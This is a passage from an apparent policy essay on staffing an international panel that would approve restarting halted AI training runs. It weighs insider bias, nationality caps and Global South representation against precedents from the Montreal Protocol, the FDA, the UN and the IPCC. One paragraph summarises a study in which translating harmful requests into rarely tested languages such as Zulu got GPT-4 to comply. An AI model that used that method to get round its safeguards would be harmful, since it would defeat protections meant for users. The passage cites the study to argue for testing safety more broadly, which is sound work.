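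Electronics firms, for example, cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113. Engineers from some of these firms sat on the solvents committee, compared the alternatives they were trying at work and reported that the industry could switch sooner than governments had assumed. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, stopped using CFC-113 in the early 1990s. Fire-protection specialists similarly judged that recycled stocks of halons, the gases in many fire extinguishers, could cover the remaining essential uses, and rich countries stopped making halons at the start of 1994. Outsiders could hardly have produced this advice, because much of the evidence came from inside the factories.

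The committee on methyl bromide went much less smoothly. Farmers use this gas to kill soil pests before planting crops such as strawberries. The committee's members included people from companies that made or applied the gas, and specialists who worked with growers. Rich countries had to stop most uses by 2005 but could request exemptions where they had no feasible alternative, and the committee assessed these requests. The United States asked to keep using more than a third of the amount it used in 1991. Growers complained that the committee overrated the alternatives, while environmental groups said that the exemptions were far too generous and that some members had a stake in them. Governments failed to agree in November 2003 and had to hold the treaty's first extraordinary meeting the following March. They later tightened the committee's procedures, including its rules on declaring interests.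 The exemptions shrank over the next decade, and the last American one covered 2016.

The electronics engineers and the methyl bromide specialists both had ties to industry, but their incentives differed. The electronics firms bought CFC-113 but did not sell it, so once they knew supplies would end, they gained by finding a substitute early. Companies that sold methyl bromide gained as long as the committee found no substitute. Developers' engineers are more like the methyl bromide specialists, because their employers make money if the panel accepts the safety case.

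A good substitute was also easy to demonstrate, because a sceptic could visit a factory that cleaned its circuit boards without CFC-113 and see that the boards worked. There is no equivalent test for the claim that an unfinished model will be safe, so a restart panel would have to take more on trust.

### Nine people and an unsafe run

An invented example shows how skill and shared bias combine. Suppose nine outsiders vote on a training run that is in fact unsafe, and the majority decides. Each gives the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least five are right is 90%, which is the sum of C(9,k) × 0.7<sup>k</sup> × 0.3<sup>9−k</sup> for k from 5 to 9, where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from nine. The panel is right more often than any one member because the members' mistakes tend to cancel out, as the French mathematician Condorcet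 showed in 1785.

If nine insiders who know more replace them, each is normally right 85% of the time, and a majority is right 99.4% of the time. But in one case in five, something they share, such as faith in a standard forecasting method or a wish to see training resume, leads all of them to vote wrongly for a restart. The panel is therefore right in 0.8 × 99.4%, or about 80%, of cases.

Mixing outsiders and insiders hardly helps. A panel of five outsiders and four insiders is right 97% of the time when the insiders judge independently. When the insiders err together, all five outsiders must be right to outvote them, which happens 17% of the time. Overall, the panel is right 81% of the time.

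Suppose instead that insiders serve only as witnesses before nine outsiders, and that their testimony raises each outsider's accuracy from 70% to 78%. The panel is then right 97% of the time. If the testimony is misleading in the same one case in five, and lowers each outsider's accuracy to 60% in those cases, the panel is still right 92% of the time overall.

| Panel | Correctly refuses an unsafe run | Correctly approves a safe run |
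|---|---|---|
| Nine outsiders | 90% | 90% |
| Nine insiders | 80% | Over 99% |
| Five outsiders and four insiders | 81% | 97% |
| Nine outsiders, insiders as reliable witnesses | 97% | 97% |
| Nine outsiders, witnesses misleading in one case in five | 92% | At least 97% |

The right-hand column shows the drawback of excluding insiders. They almost never refuse a safe run, because their shared bias towards restarting gives the right answer in that case, whereas the outsiders refuse one safe run in ten. If half of all applications were unsafe, the outsiders would be the better choice as long as a wrongful approval did at least about as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If only one in ten were unsafe, a wrongful approval would have to do about eight times as much harm for the outsiders to be the better choice. People who fear losing control of AI would put the ratio far higher, but someone who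 thinks the danger is modest and the benefits large might not.

### Which assumptions matter most?

The insiders lose because they share errors. On average, each insider judges 68% of unsafe runs correctly, only slightly below the outsiders' 70%. If the insiders made the same number of mistakes but on different files, their panel would score 87% instead of 80%. If the chance of a shared error fell below about 9%, nine insiders would beat nine outsiders. Enlarging the panel to fifteen would raise the outsiders' score to 95%, but no number of insiders would score above 80%.

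The 20% is invented, but the drug votes suggest that it is not absurd. Suppose a tie to the sponsor makes a member vote yes regardless of the evidence in some fraction of cases and has no effect in the rest. That fraction would have to be about 23% to raise the chance of a yes vote from 52% to 63%, as in Pham-Kanter's study. For members of a sponsor's advisory board, it would have to be about 67%. Her figures don't show whether members with ties make mistakes on the same drugs, although nine of the ten voted the same way on Bextra, and nine did on Vioxx.

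The assumption that outsiders make their mistakes independently is more doubtful than the assumption that each is right 70% of the time. They would all read the same file, rely on the same technical staff and perhaps trust the same flawed test. If a shared mistake led all of them to approve an unsafe run in about 12% of cases, they would do no better than the insiders. Their advantage would also disappear if each were right only about 63% of the time. Individual accuracy could easily fall below that if the body excluded insiders and filled the seats with poorly qualified outsiders.

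The number of insiders matters too. One insider among eight outsiders leaves the score for an unsafe run at 90% and raises the score for a safe one to 93%. With two insiders, the score for an unsafe run falls to 88%. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016) found that about 13% of participants at the typical FDA meeting had a conflict, which is close to the one in nine above. That may be why removing them so rarely changed a result. On the painkiller committee, almost one in three had a conflict.

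### Insiders as voters and as witnesses

An insider brings the same knowledge and bias to a panel whether they vote or testify. A biased vote counts in full, but an insider who only testifies has to persuade the outsiders who vote, and they can question the testimony, compare it with other evidence or ignore it. In the example, a shared bias makes all nine insiders vote the wrong way, but when they only testify, each outsider still has a 60% chance of voting correctly.

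The FDA can hear from people with ties to industry without giving them a vote. A limited waiver lets a committee member with a conflict of interest join the discussion but not vote. Some committees have a non-voting member who represents industry, though in April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced plans to remove these representatives where the law allows it. The agency also invites guest speakers, who can present evidence despite a conflict if they acknowledge it. At the opioid meetings that GAO examined, 15 of the 22 guest speakers disclosed financial interests.

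Members of the public can testify too, and Gentilini and colleagues report that speakers with financial conflicts consistently gave more favourable testimony, with odds 3.0 to 6.1 times those of other speakers. This is partly because companies help to choose who attends. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 occasions on which a sponsor had flown in a speaker, and 32 on which a patient group that testified had received money from a company with a stake in the outcome. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) report in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that these representatives on the committees can have similar ties, to which the FDA has paid less attention. A restart panel should therefore choose its own witnesses. It should select the applicant's engineers by name from the people who did the work, and should also hear from former employees.

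Misleading testimony could cancel the benefit of hearing witnesses. If it reduced each outsider's accuracy to about 55% in one case in five, the panel's score would fall back to 90%, the same as without witnesses. The coin experiments suggest that this danger is real, since listeners who knew about a conflict of interest still discounted the advice too little. One defence is an adversarial hearing, in which someone argues against the applicant. Another is for the technical staff to finish their own tests before the witnesses appear, so that panel members can compare an engineer's explanation with the results.

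## What do limits by nationality cost in expertise?

Rules against ties to developers shrink the pool of people who could sit on a restart panel. A nationality cap, which limits how many members may come from one country, shrinks it further. How much expertise the panel loses depends mainly on the number of seats. A panel of a dozen could probably find enough qualified members under a strict cap, but a panel of forty might have to fill some seats with people who can't judge a restart.

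### From a principle to a formula

Under Article 101(3) of the UN Charter, the paramount consideration in hiring UN staff must be efficiency, competence and integrity, but the UN must also pay "due regard" to recruiting as widely as possible across the world. On a plain reading, the UN can use geography to choose between two good candidates but not to justify hiring a poor one.

Governments wanted a measure they could count, so since the 1960s the General Assembly has used target ranges for how many of a few thousand professional posts each member state's nationals should hold. The midpoint of a country's range is N × (0.40/193 + 0.05p + 0.55c), where N is the number of posts, 193 is the number of member states, p is the country's share of the world's population and c is its share of the UN's regular budget. The range extends 15% above and below the midpoint, with extra room for small states.

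If there were 3,000 such posts, the midpoint for the United States, which has 4% of the world's population and pays 22% of the budget, would be about 375. China's would be about 360 and a small island state's about six. The United States and China, the two largest contributors, would together have roughly a quarter of the posts, whereas a cap of two members per country on a panel of forty would limit them to a tenth of the seats.

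The ranges are only targets, and in recent years the United States, China and Japan have fallen below theirs. Governments compete hardest for the top jobs. The General Assembly has repeatedly declared that no senior post belongs to any one country, yet for about two decades the head of peacekeeping has been French, the head of humanitarian affairs British and the head of economic and social affairs Chinese.

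Article 101 of the UN Charter covers employees. If the AI body belonged to the UN, the article would apply to its technical staff but not to panel members serving as independent experts, so governments could write any rule they liked for the panel. They have already written their own rules for the UN's scientific panel on AI.

### How the UN panel got its cap

The negotiations began without a nationality limit. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarized the first consultations, proposed choosing experts for their scientific merit while ensuring geographical balance. The limit appeared in late June, changed in July and came back in August.

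| Date in 2025 | Limit on members | How nominations would work |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | None | Open nominations, overseen by a selection committee |
| 15 May | None reported | A committee of 20 appoints the panel; states nominate and elect ten of the 20 |
| Early June | None | The Secretary-General proposes a list, giving due consideration to nominations from states and others |
| 24 June | Two per nationality | As in early June |
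| 17 July | Two per affiliation | As before, but with no mention of nominations from states |
| 26 August (adopted) | Two per nationality and two per affiliation | Due consideration to nominations from states only |

CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes an appointment committee that would have given governments a direct role in choosing members. The early-June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) no longer included the committee. Instead, the Secretary-General would draw up a list for the General Assembly to appoint. The United Nations draft of 24 June added the cap of two members per nationality.

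The United Nations draft of 17 July would have suited a government that cared most about expertise, because it limited members by employer instead of by nationality. Read literally, it would have allowed forty Americans from twenty institutions, though it still called for geographical balance and added a call for candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. Chan Valverde (2025), the Costa Rican diplomat who led the talks with a Spanish colleague, put the draft under a "silence procedure", which means that a text passes unless a government objects by a deadline, in this case one o'clock the next afternoon. The text changed again before the General Assembly adopted it more than five weeks later, so at least one government presumably objected.

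The final resolution combined the two limits, restored the nominations from states and kept the sentence about developing countries. The UN General Assembly also dropped the Charter's order of priorities and listed expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance together, without saying which should come first if they conflict.

The published drafts don't show which governments asked for the cap, but some positions are public. The G77, the main bloc of developing countries, said it had stressed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" (*Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2025). Iran went further and wanted member states to keep firm control of the selection (Rahimi-Midani, *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, 2025). The European Union's representative told the Assembly that the EU had consistently given priority to the panel's scientific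 independence (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The cap may have survived because it helps almost every country except the few with more than two strong candidates.

Rahimi-Midani warned that the cap might exclude world-class people, especially those with two nationalities, and would still let powerful states influence appointments quietly. The advisory panel probably lost little expertise to the cap, because its subject was broad and it had more than 2,600 candidates. But the United States and China both filled their two seats. According to the Inquirer, the Americans are Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining and high-performance computing, and Martha Palmer, a retired professor of linguistics. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Wang Jian, a specialist in cloud computing.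 All four may be excellent choices for a report on AI in general, but if a restart panel had the same cap and the same members, no other American or Chinese expert could join to check a developer's forecast.

### Minimums as well as maximums

*The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) reports that the EU panel must have between one and three experts from each EU country and from each European Free Trade Association country that the rules cover. At least 80% of the panel's members must come from these countries. On a panel of sixty, that reserves 48 seats for experts from these countries and leaves at most twelve for everyone else.

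A minimum number of experts per country can reduce a panel's expertise more than a maximum. A cap of three excludes a country's fourth-best candidate, who may be very good. A minimum of one requires the panel to seat the best candidate from Malta or Liechtenstein, regardless of how strong that person is. About half the EU panel's seats go to meeting the minimum.

The EU can accept its panel's restriction to Europe because the panel advises on European law, covers many subjects and gives each difficult task to a few chosen members. The same restriction would seriously handicap a restart panel, especially as European research has lost ground. ETH Zurich and Oxford have both dropped out of the top group in a new ranking of where elite AI researchers work (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

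### Where the experts work and where they come from

That ranking comes from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports its main result, that 40.6% of top researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 27.1% three years earlier, while the American share fell from 46.4% to 34.2%.

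The Economist reached similar figures in March 2026 from a random sample of 600 papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. It also recorded where the papers' almost 4,000 authors took their first degrees, a rough guide to where they come from. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, counts frontier models by the nationality of the organisation that released them.

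| Share in 2025 | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace of top researchers (Carnegie Endowment) | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| Workplace of NeurIPS authors (The Economist) | 32% | 37% | 31% |
| First degree of NeurIPS authors (The Economist) | 12% | 50% | 38% |
| Frontier models released (*Artificial Intelligence*) | 41% | 48% | 10% |

These figures probably overstate China's share of the people who could judge a restart. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while America's best researchers increasingly work at companies that publish little. It cites figures from Digital Science, a data firm, showing that 47% of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West. In the count of models, a low-cost copy of last year's methods also carries the same weight as a record-breaking system, provided both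 meet the study's definition of "frontier".

Many AI researchers work outside their country of origin, which matters for a cap by nationality. Among authors at American institutions, about 35% took their first degree in China, and about the same share took it in the United States. The first 11 researchers Meta named for its superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*). The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved in the opposite direction.

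Most Chinese AI researchers who move to the United States stay. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

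A cap based on passports would count a Chinese citizen who trains models in San Francisco against China's two seats, though Beijing might regard that person as an American expert. If the same engineer became a US citizen, they would lose their Chinese citizenship under Chinese law and compete for an American seat while doing the same job. An Indian, a Canadian and a French citizen at the same American company could fill three other countries' seats, so the panel could look international when all its members knew the same company's way of working.

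A panel would also need people who know how Chinese developers work. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to R1, the model with which the Chinese company DeepSeek startled its American rivals in January 2025, had a degree from outside China. A Chinese engineer who has spent ten years in California may easily read a DeepSeek file written in Chinese but have no experience of how the company trains its models.

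### One hundred candidates

Suppose 100 people are qualified to sit on the panel. Sixty are American, 20 are Chinese and the other 20 come from ten countries, two from each. With a cap of two per country, at most 2 + 2 + (10 × 2) = 24 of them can serve together. That is enough to fill a panel of 12, but a panel of 40 would have 16 empty seats.

The panel of 12 still loses some expertise. The best 12 of the 100 have an average rank of 6.5. Under the cap, the panel would take two Americans, two Chinese and about eight of the other 20, and if skill is unrelated to nationality, the average rank would fall to around 16. All 12 would still be qualified. Whether the difference matters depends on how much better the sixth-best judge of a training run is than the sixteenth, which nobody has measured.

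The panel of 40 has a worse problem because 16 of its seats are empty. It could fill them with unqualified people, leave them empty or raise the cap. Suppose qualified members judge a file correctly 70% of the time and unqualified members 50% of the time. Suppose also that all members judge independently and that a tied vote counts as half right.

| Panel | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| 40 qualified members, no cap | Over 99% |
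| 24 qualified members, 16 seats empty | 98% |
| 24 qualified members and 16 unqualified | 94% |

Filling the seats raises the panel's error rate from about 2% to 6%, so the panel would do better to leave them empty. Governments that had been promised seats would find that hard to accept, which is a good reason to make the panel small from the start. Filling 40 seats with qualified people would require raising the cap to ten per country, and Americans and Chinese would then hold half the seats.

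Even the panel of 12 depends on people agreeing to serve. If half of each group refuses, only one candidate remains in each of the ten smaller countries, and the maximum number who can serve together falls from 24 to 14. Two more refusals from the smaller countries would reduce it to 12, just enough to fill the panel.

How much expertise the limits exclude also depends on whether "American" refers to citizenship or workplace. If the 60 work in the United States but aren't all citizens, and their origins match those of the NeurIPS authors there, about 21 are American, 21 are Chinese and 18 are from other countries. At best, those 18 come in pairs from nine countries that had no candidate before, and 42 people could serve together, enough for a panel of 40. At worst, they all come from the ten countries that already have two candidates each, and the total stays at 24. Countries other than the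 United States and China probably have more qualified citizens than a list of workplaces suggests, but many of those citizens work for American companies and would have to leave before they could serve.

Experts excluded by a nationality cap can still help. The UN resolution lets its panel set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. A restart body could apply the cap only to voting members, and hire an American forecasting specialist as technical staff or call one as a witness.

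### Does nationality affect how well international staff perform?

Research on international organisations offers little direct evidence on how nationality limits affect expertise, because most of it measures who gets the jobs, not how well they do them.

In *Who Runs the International System?*, Novosad and Werker (2019) examined which countries' nationals held the UN Secretariat's most senior posts over about sixty years, and what characteristics those countries had. Small, rich democracies, such as the Nordic countries, held the most senior posts relative to their size. Countries that spent more on diplomacy or had more economic and military power also did better, even after the researchers adjusted for measures of competence and integrity. Without quotas, then, appointments depended partly on how well governments lobbied, not only on merit.

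In *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats*, Parizek and Stephen (2021) found that staff across the UN system came to reflect the world's population more closely between 1997 and 2015. This change could help show whether wider recruitment harms performance, but the study did not measure the quality of the work.

For *Birds of a Feather?*, Heinzel, Richter and colleagues (2021) surveyed senior civil servants in more than 100 countries about whether the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank were impartial. They tested several explanations for the answers, including whether the official's country had too few nationals on the staff. They found substantial support for another explanation, that officials saw the institutions as impartial when the institutions shared the officials' economic ideas. If the same holds for AI, a government that thinks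 the danger is exaggerated may distrust a cautious panel even if one of its own citizens is on it.

The evidence on performance comes from other kinds of international work. In *Good Countries or Good Projects?*, Denizer, Kaufmann and Kraay (2013) examined more than 6,000 World Bank projects and found that results varied much more within countries than between them, and that a project manager's track record helped predict success. This counts against rules that pass over the best person for a job. However, Bove and Ruggeri (2016) found in *Kinds of Blue* that UN peacekeeping missions with troops from a wider mix of countries tended to see less violence against civilians. But knowing different languages and customs helps soldiers who patrol a town, and may not help people who read a training forecast in the same way. The UN also doesn't assign troops to missions at random.

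Nuclear inspection is a more direct example of how limits by nationality can remove expertise. Governments may refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in September 2023 Iran barred several, reportedly French and German, in a dispute with Western governments. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors in the country. The agency is large and has trained inspectors for decades, so it could send others. A restart body with only twelve engineers who understand forecasts could lose a third of them in the same way, so its treaty should not let an applicant's government reject staff because of their nationality.

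### Whose definition of merit?

Filling some seats by nationality does not necessarily make a panel's decisions worse. People who oppose quotas often argue that every such seat is taken from someone better, and in the example of 100 candidates this is true of the ranking. But once everyone is good enough to understand the file, a twelfth member who makes different mistakes from the other eleven may help more than one who is slightly more skilled but learnt the work in the same team. In the earlier voting example, the nine insiders did badly because they shared the same errors.

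However, nationality is a poor guide to which experts will make different mistakes. Citizens of ten countries may all have earned doctorates at Stanford and worked at Google. A limit by current or former employer would do more to keep members' mistakes independent, which is a point in favour of the July draft. The final resolution's limit by affiliation helps less, because members who spent years together at one developer may now list different universities.

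Defenders of quotas have a stronger reply, which is that the leading countries usually decide what counts as merit. A committee that ranks candidates by papers in English, citations and degrees from famous universities will favour people who could afford to study and publish in a few places. Which country leads in AI also depends heavily on the measure. China leads on NeurIPS papers and the United States would probably lead on experience of the most capable closed models, so each has an obvious reason to prefer the measure that favours it.

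The developing countries' bloc told the General Assembly in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) that selection should be "merit-based" while ensuring regional and academic diversity. Developing countries also make a separate case for seats, based partly on who would bear the consequences of a restart.

The reply is less convincing for the narrowest skills. The body can test whether someone can check a scaling forecast, so the result does not depend on who defines merit. It could give candidates the early results of several finished training runs, with the names removed, and ask them to predict the final loss and the resulting abilities and to list the missing evidence. Markers who did not know the candidates' names or countries could score the answers against what happened. The body could then set a pass mark and apply the cap only among those who passed.

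Such a test would still favour people who have had enough computing power to practise, and in most countries hardly anyone has. There are people to train, however. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 50,000 leading AI authors and inventors in India and 11,000 in Brazil, using data that exclude China. A year's course with real training records would cost little compared with the rest of the body's budget, and each additional country with two people who pass would add two to the 24 who could serve together.

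## What does Global South representation add to the judgement?

Training people in India or Brazil to check a forecast would give a restart panel more qualified members. But the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) also has reasons for wanting seats that are unrelated to forecasting skill. The fairness argument is that people who would bear the risk of a restart, or be harmed by a longer halt, should have a say in the decision. The knowledge argument is that members from these countries see harms and benefits that American and Chinese engineers miss. The compliance argument is that governments are more likely to accept decisions they helped to make.

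Fairness matters for deciding how much risk is acceptable, but hardly at all for estimating how risky a run is. Knowledge can improve both judgements. Compliance depends more on what governments think of the process than on the panel's reasoning.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Two panel members can agree on every fact about a run, including the probability p that it ends in catastrophe, and still vote differently on whether to approve it. Approval makes sense if p × H is less than (1 − p) × B, where H is the harm of a catastrophe and B is the benefit of restarting now instead of later. The highest acceptable probability is therefore B / (B + H). A member who thinks a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay would accept a risk of up to about 0.1%. One who puts the ratio at 100, perhaps because better models might help cure a disease common in their country,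 would accept up to about 1%. If both put the risk at 0.5%, the first would vote against the run and the second for it.

More than four-fifths of the world's people live in developing countries, so most victims of a global catastrophe would live there, while most of the AI developers' shareholders live elsewhere. That is a good reason to give those countries a say in setting the limit, but that doesn't show how they would use it. A government that is short of doctors may want a restart sooner than a rich country's government would, while one that expects AI to destroy jobs at home and send the profits abroad may prefer to wait.

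Fairness is a weaker reason for allocating seats on a small technical panel. A computer scientist from Nairobi has no mandate to accept a risk on behalf of Kenyans, whereas a minister is at least accountable to someone. A larger body of governments could set the limit on acceptable risk in advance and leave the panel to judge whether a training run falls below it. The panel would still have to make some value judgements, because nobody can measure such a risk to a tenth of a percent and members would have to decide how to treat the uncertainty.

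### What might other members notice?

The best evidence for the knowledge argument comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose volunteer scientists assess climate research. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst who helped write its sixth report, objected to the economic models behind its projections. According to The Intercept (2022), those models assume that the South stays poor and the North stays rich throughout the century, and that the South converts huge areas of land to absorb carbon. African Arguments' *We're not quite there yet* (2024) reports that many Southern scientists share the concern that such scenarios burden poorer countries unfairly. Readers who took these assumptions for granted could easily miss them because they were inside technical models.

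The Carnegie Endowment suggests that the shortage of leading Southern climate scientists may also be one reason climate adaptation projects get too little money. Time noted that the sixth report covered equality and justice far more than earlier ones, and credited the stronger voice of countries already suffering from climate change. Greater numbers can't fully explain the change, because the share of authors from developing countries rose only from 31% to 35% between the fifth and sixth reports, by one count reported in Gulf Times.

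A safety case contains similar assumptions. It might assume that banks and hospitals will take only weeks to fix any software flaws an AI finds. A member who had worked in a ministry with two security engineers would doubt that. It might also rely on safety tests in English. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got OpenAI's GPT-4 to respond to 79% of a set of harmful requests by translating them into rarely tested languages such as Zulu, compared with under 1% in English. Technical staff could run such tests without anyone from South Africa on the panel, but someone has to think to ask for them.

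Local knowledge adds little to the forecast itself, since a loss curve looks the same everywhere. In *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, Tandon (2023) reports that the IPCC's physical science group has consistently had the lowest share of authors from the Global South of its three groups. That may have as much to do with the cost of climate modelling as with whose knowledge the work needs.

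### What did developing countries ask for?

In the negotiations over the UN's AI panel, developing countries wanted a formal role for governments as well as seats for their own experts. The G77, their main bloc, proposed in March 2025 that government representatives form a plenary above the scientists and elect a leadership bureau. Independent scientists, chosen on merit, would do the assessments, and geographical representation would be a priority at every level. The bloc strongly rejected a separate selection committee. It also wanted fellowships or training programmes like those of the IPCC.

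Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc, describes a milder request for more involvement in nominations and a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative guidance. He writes that the Global North fervently opposed any channel for government influence.

The G77 got part of what it wanted. The UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to consider governments' nominations and required one of the two co-chairs to come from a developing country, but it created no plenary. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the G77 said capacity-building was its top priority. The resolution mostly leaves capacity-building to a separate annual meeting of governments, which lasts up to two days, and only encourages donors to pay for travel from developing countries.

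In February 2026, the G77 backed all forty proposed members, praised the effort to ensure broad geographical spread and regretted that anyone had called a vote. This gives the compliance argument some support, because the bloc had lost on the panel's structure and still endorsed its proposed members. But the endorsement committed the bloc to little, since the panel can't order any government to do anything.

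In *Participant Diversity*, Standring quotes an IPCC contributor who thought half a dozen white European men could write a good climate report, but it would have a fraction of the impact. This is one participant's opinion, and nobody has tested it by publishing the same report under different authors' names.

The compliance argument also fits a plenary better than it fits expert seats. A government finds it awkward to defy a decision it voted for, but it isn't bound by the views of an independent scientist who is one of its citizens. A plenary that could overturn the panel would give governments a vote, but it would also expose each restart to their bargaining.

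The co-chair rule gives developing countries more than a symbolic role, because the co-chairs help write the panel's working rules and answer questions from the General Assembly. The current co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Ressa's expertise suits a panel that also studies AI's effects on society. On a restart panel, a co-chair who couldn't assess the file would depend on the other's account of it, so both would need to pass the same technical test.

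### Whom does a member represent?

Half of the UN panel's forty members come from developing countries, if these include China (which has two members), Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Six of these twenty work mainly at universities in rich countries, and a seventh works in Africa for an American company.

| Member | Nationality | Main employer |
|---|---|---|
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Princeton University |
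| Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | ETH Zurich |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Rita Orji | Nigeria | Dalhousie University, Canada |
| Alvitta Ottley | Saint Kitts and Nevis | Washington University in St. Louis |
| Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | University of Luxembourg |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft, in Kenya |

Some other cases are less clear. Bilal Mateen, from Pakistan, works for PATH, a health nonprofit with headquarters in Seattle, and Ressa also teaches at Columbia University. Bissyandé co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso, so his work is not all in Luxembourg. Only two of the panel's eight African members have their main post at an African university. The American presence is also larger than the cap of two members per nationality suggests, because eight members with other nationalities work mainly for American institutions, four at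 universities and four at companies.

The IPCC has a similar gap between citizenship and workplace. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, reports that half of the seventh report's authors are citizens of Southern countries, but only 42% work in one. Tandon counts all of Asia except Japan as Southern. By that definition, about 58% of the UN panel's members are Southern citizens and 43% work in the South.

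Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, so officially none of these people represents a country. A professor who grew up in Lagos and teaches in Boston may still know Nigeria well through family, students and joint research, and may have had better access to computing than colleagues who stayed. This background supports the knowledge argument, though less with each year abroad. It does little for fairness, because a restart would affect the professor mainly as a resident of Boston, and the Nigerian government may not see the professor as its own choice.

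The country where experts work may also influence them. Crippa and Bayer matched about 3,600 government comments on a draft IPCC summary to the authors responsible for each passage (*The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, 2026). A comment had a 43% predicted chance of changing the text if none of those authors was an academic working in the commenting country, and a 63% chance if about a third were. Authors who worked outside universities and research institutes, including those in ministries, showed no clear effect. Crippa and Bayer therefore attribute the pattern to academics' hopes for grants and appointments, not to government pressure.

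If they are right, a Senegalese professor in New Jersey might be more receptive to the US government than to Senegal's. But 77% of the authors were citizens of the country where they worked, so the effect of citizenship is hard to separate from the effect of workplace. Crippa and Bayer found no such favouritism in an experiment with 167 IPCC authors, although the sample was too small to rule it out.

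Counting by workplace has its own problems. Thirteen of the seventh IPCC report's authors work at Saudi institutions, but only five are Saudi citizens, and one works for the oil company Saudi Aramco. Candidates can also choose the category that suits them. Saheb, who has French and Algerian citizenship and lives in Paris, first sought nomination through France. The French office warned her that the competition would be extremely tough, so she applied through Algeria, with French support, and was selected.

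A restart panel would also have to count China separately from the other developing countries. China negotiates alongside the G77, but its developers would be among the applicants, so filling the developing countries' seats with Chinese experts would do little for people in countries without a developer.

### Do seats bring influence?

The share of IPCC authors who work in the South rose from 11% in the first report, in 1990, to 38% in the sixth, completed in 2023. The poorest countries gained much less. Standring calculates that low-income and lower-middle-income countries supplied 14% of authors in the sixth cycle. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but about a tenth of the seventh report's authors.

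Developing countries are well represented in the IPCC's leadership. Its chair told African Arguments that nearly two-thirds of the bureau, the group that guides the IPCC and selects authors, comes from developing countries, and that the priority now was the quality of participation in meetings. Each working group, like the UN's AI panel, has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. But senior authorship has diversified less than the writing teams as a whole. *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, by Corbera and colleagues, shows that American and British institutions had trained a dominant share of the people who wrote the fifth report on cutting emissions, including many whom the IPCC listed under other countries.

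An IPCC task group asked 1,520 contributors about their experience, mainly to study gender, and 533 replied. Only 65% of those who replied agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully. Nearly a third reported trouble getting computers or research materials, and a similar share lacked enough financial support from home. Only 9% of the replies came from Africa, so the survey may understate the difficulties there. Saheb told Tandon that the biggest barrier was the price of journal articles, which rich universities pay for. The IPCC also works in English, which excludes research in other languages.

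Meeting online during the pandemic saved travel money but didn't solve the problem. According to The Intercept, nobody spent the savings on authors' internet connections, so many lost touch with the process altogether. Debra Roberts, a South African who co-chaired one of the working groups, saw involvement fall among the authors with the fewest resources as the work dragged on. She distinguished better numbers from "actually having agency once you're in the room". Caretta and Maharaj (2024) draw the same distinction in *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion*. In *Adverse Climate*, other IPCC authors describe similar barriers from their own experience.

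Members who can't participate fully can make a panel less competent as well as less fair. If twelve members each judge a file correctly 70% of the time and vote independently, the panel is right 92% of the time, counting a tie as half right. If four of them lack the time or computing power to study the file and simply follow one confident colleague, that colleague controls five votes and the panel is right 76% of the time. With those four seats empty, it would be right 87% of the time.

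A restart panel could prevent much of this. The UN doesn't pay its panel members, which is easier to accept for a professor with a secure salary than for someone who must give up paid work. A restart panel could pay members for their time and give them all the same computing access and technical support. It could also have each member write down an estimate before discussion, so that the most fluent English speaker doesn't influence everyone else's first estimate.

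### How long would it take to build the expertise?

The IPCC has tried for decades to include developing countries more fully, but gains have been slow. In 1990 a special committee listed lack of money, people and information among the barriers these countries faced. The IPCC closed the committee at the end of that first assessment cycle, and authors still describe the same barriers. The IPCC pays for travel from developing countries, but this doesn't give people time to prepare for meetings. In *Back to basics for the IPCC*, former support staff were still recommending better training and fewer obstacles for Southern authors. The IPCC has hired the consultancy EY to run inclusion training, but the sessions began only in December 2025 (IPCC, 2026).

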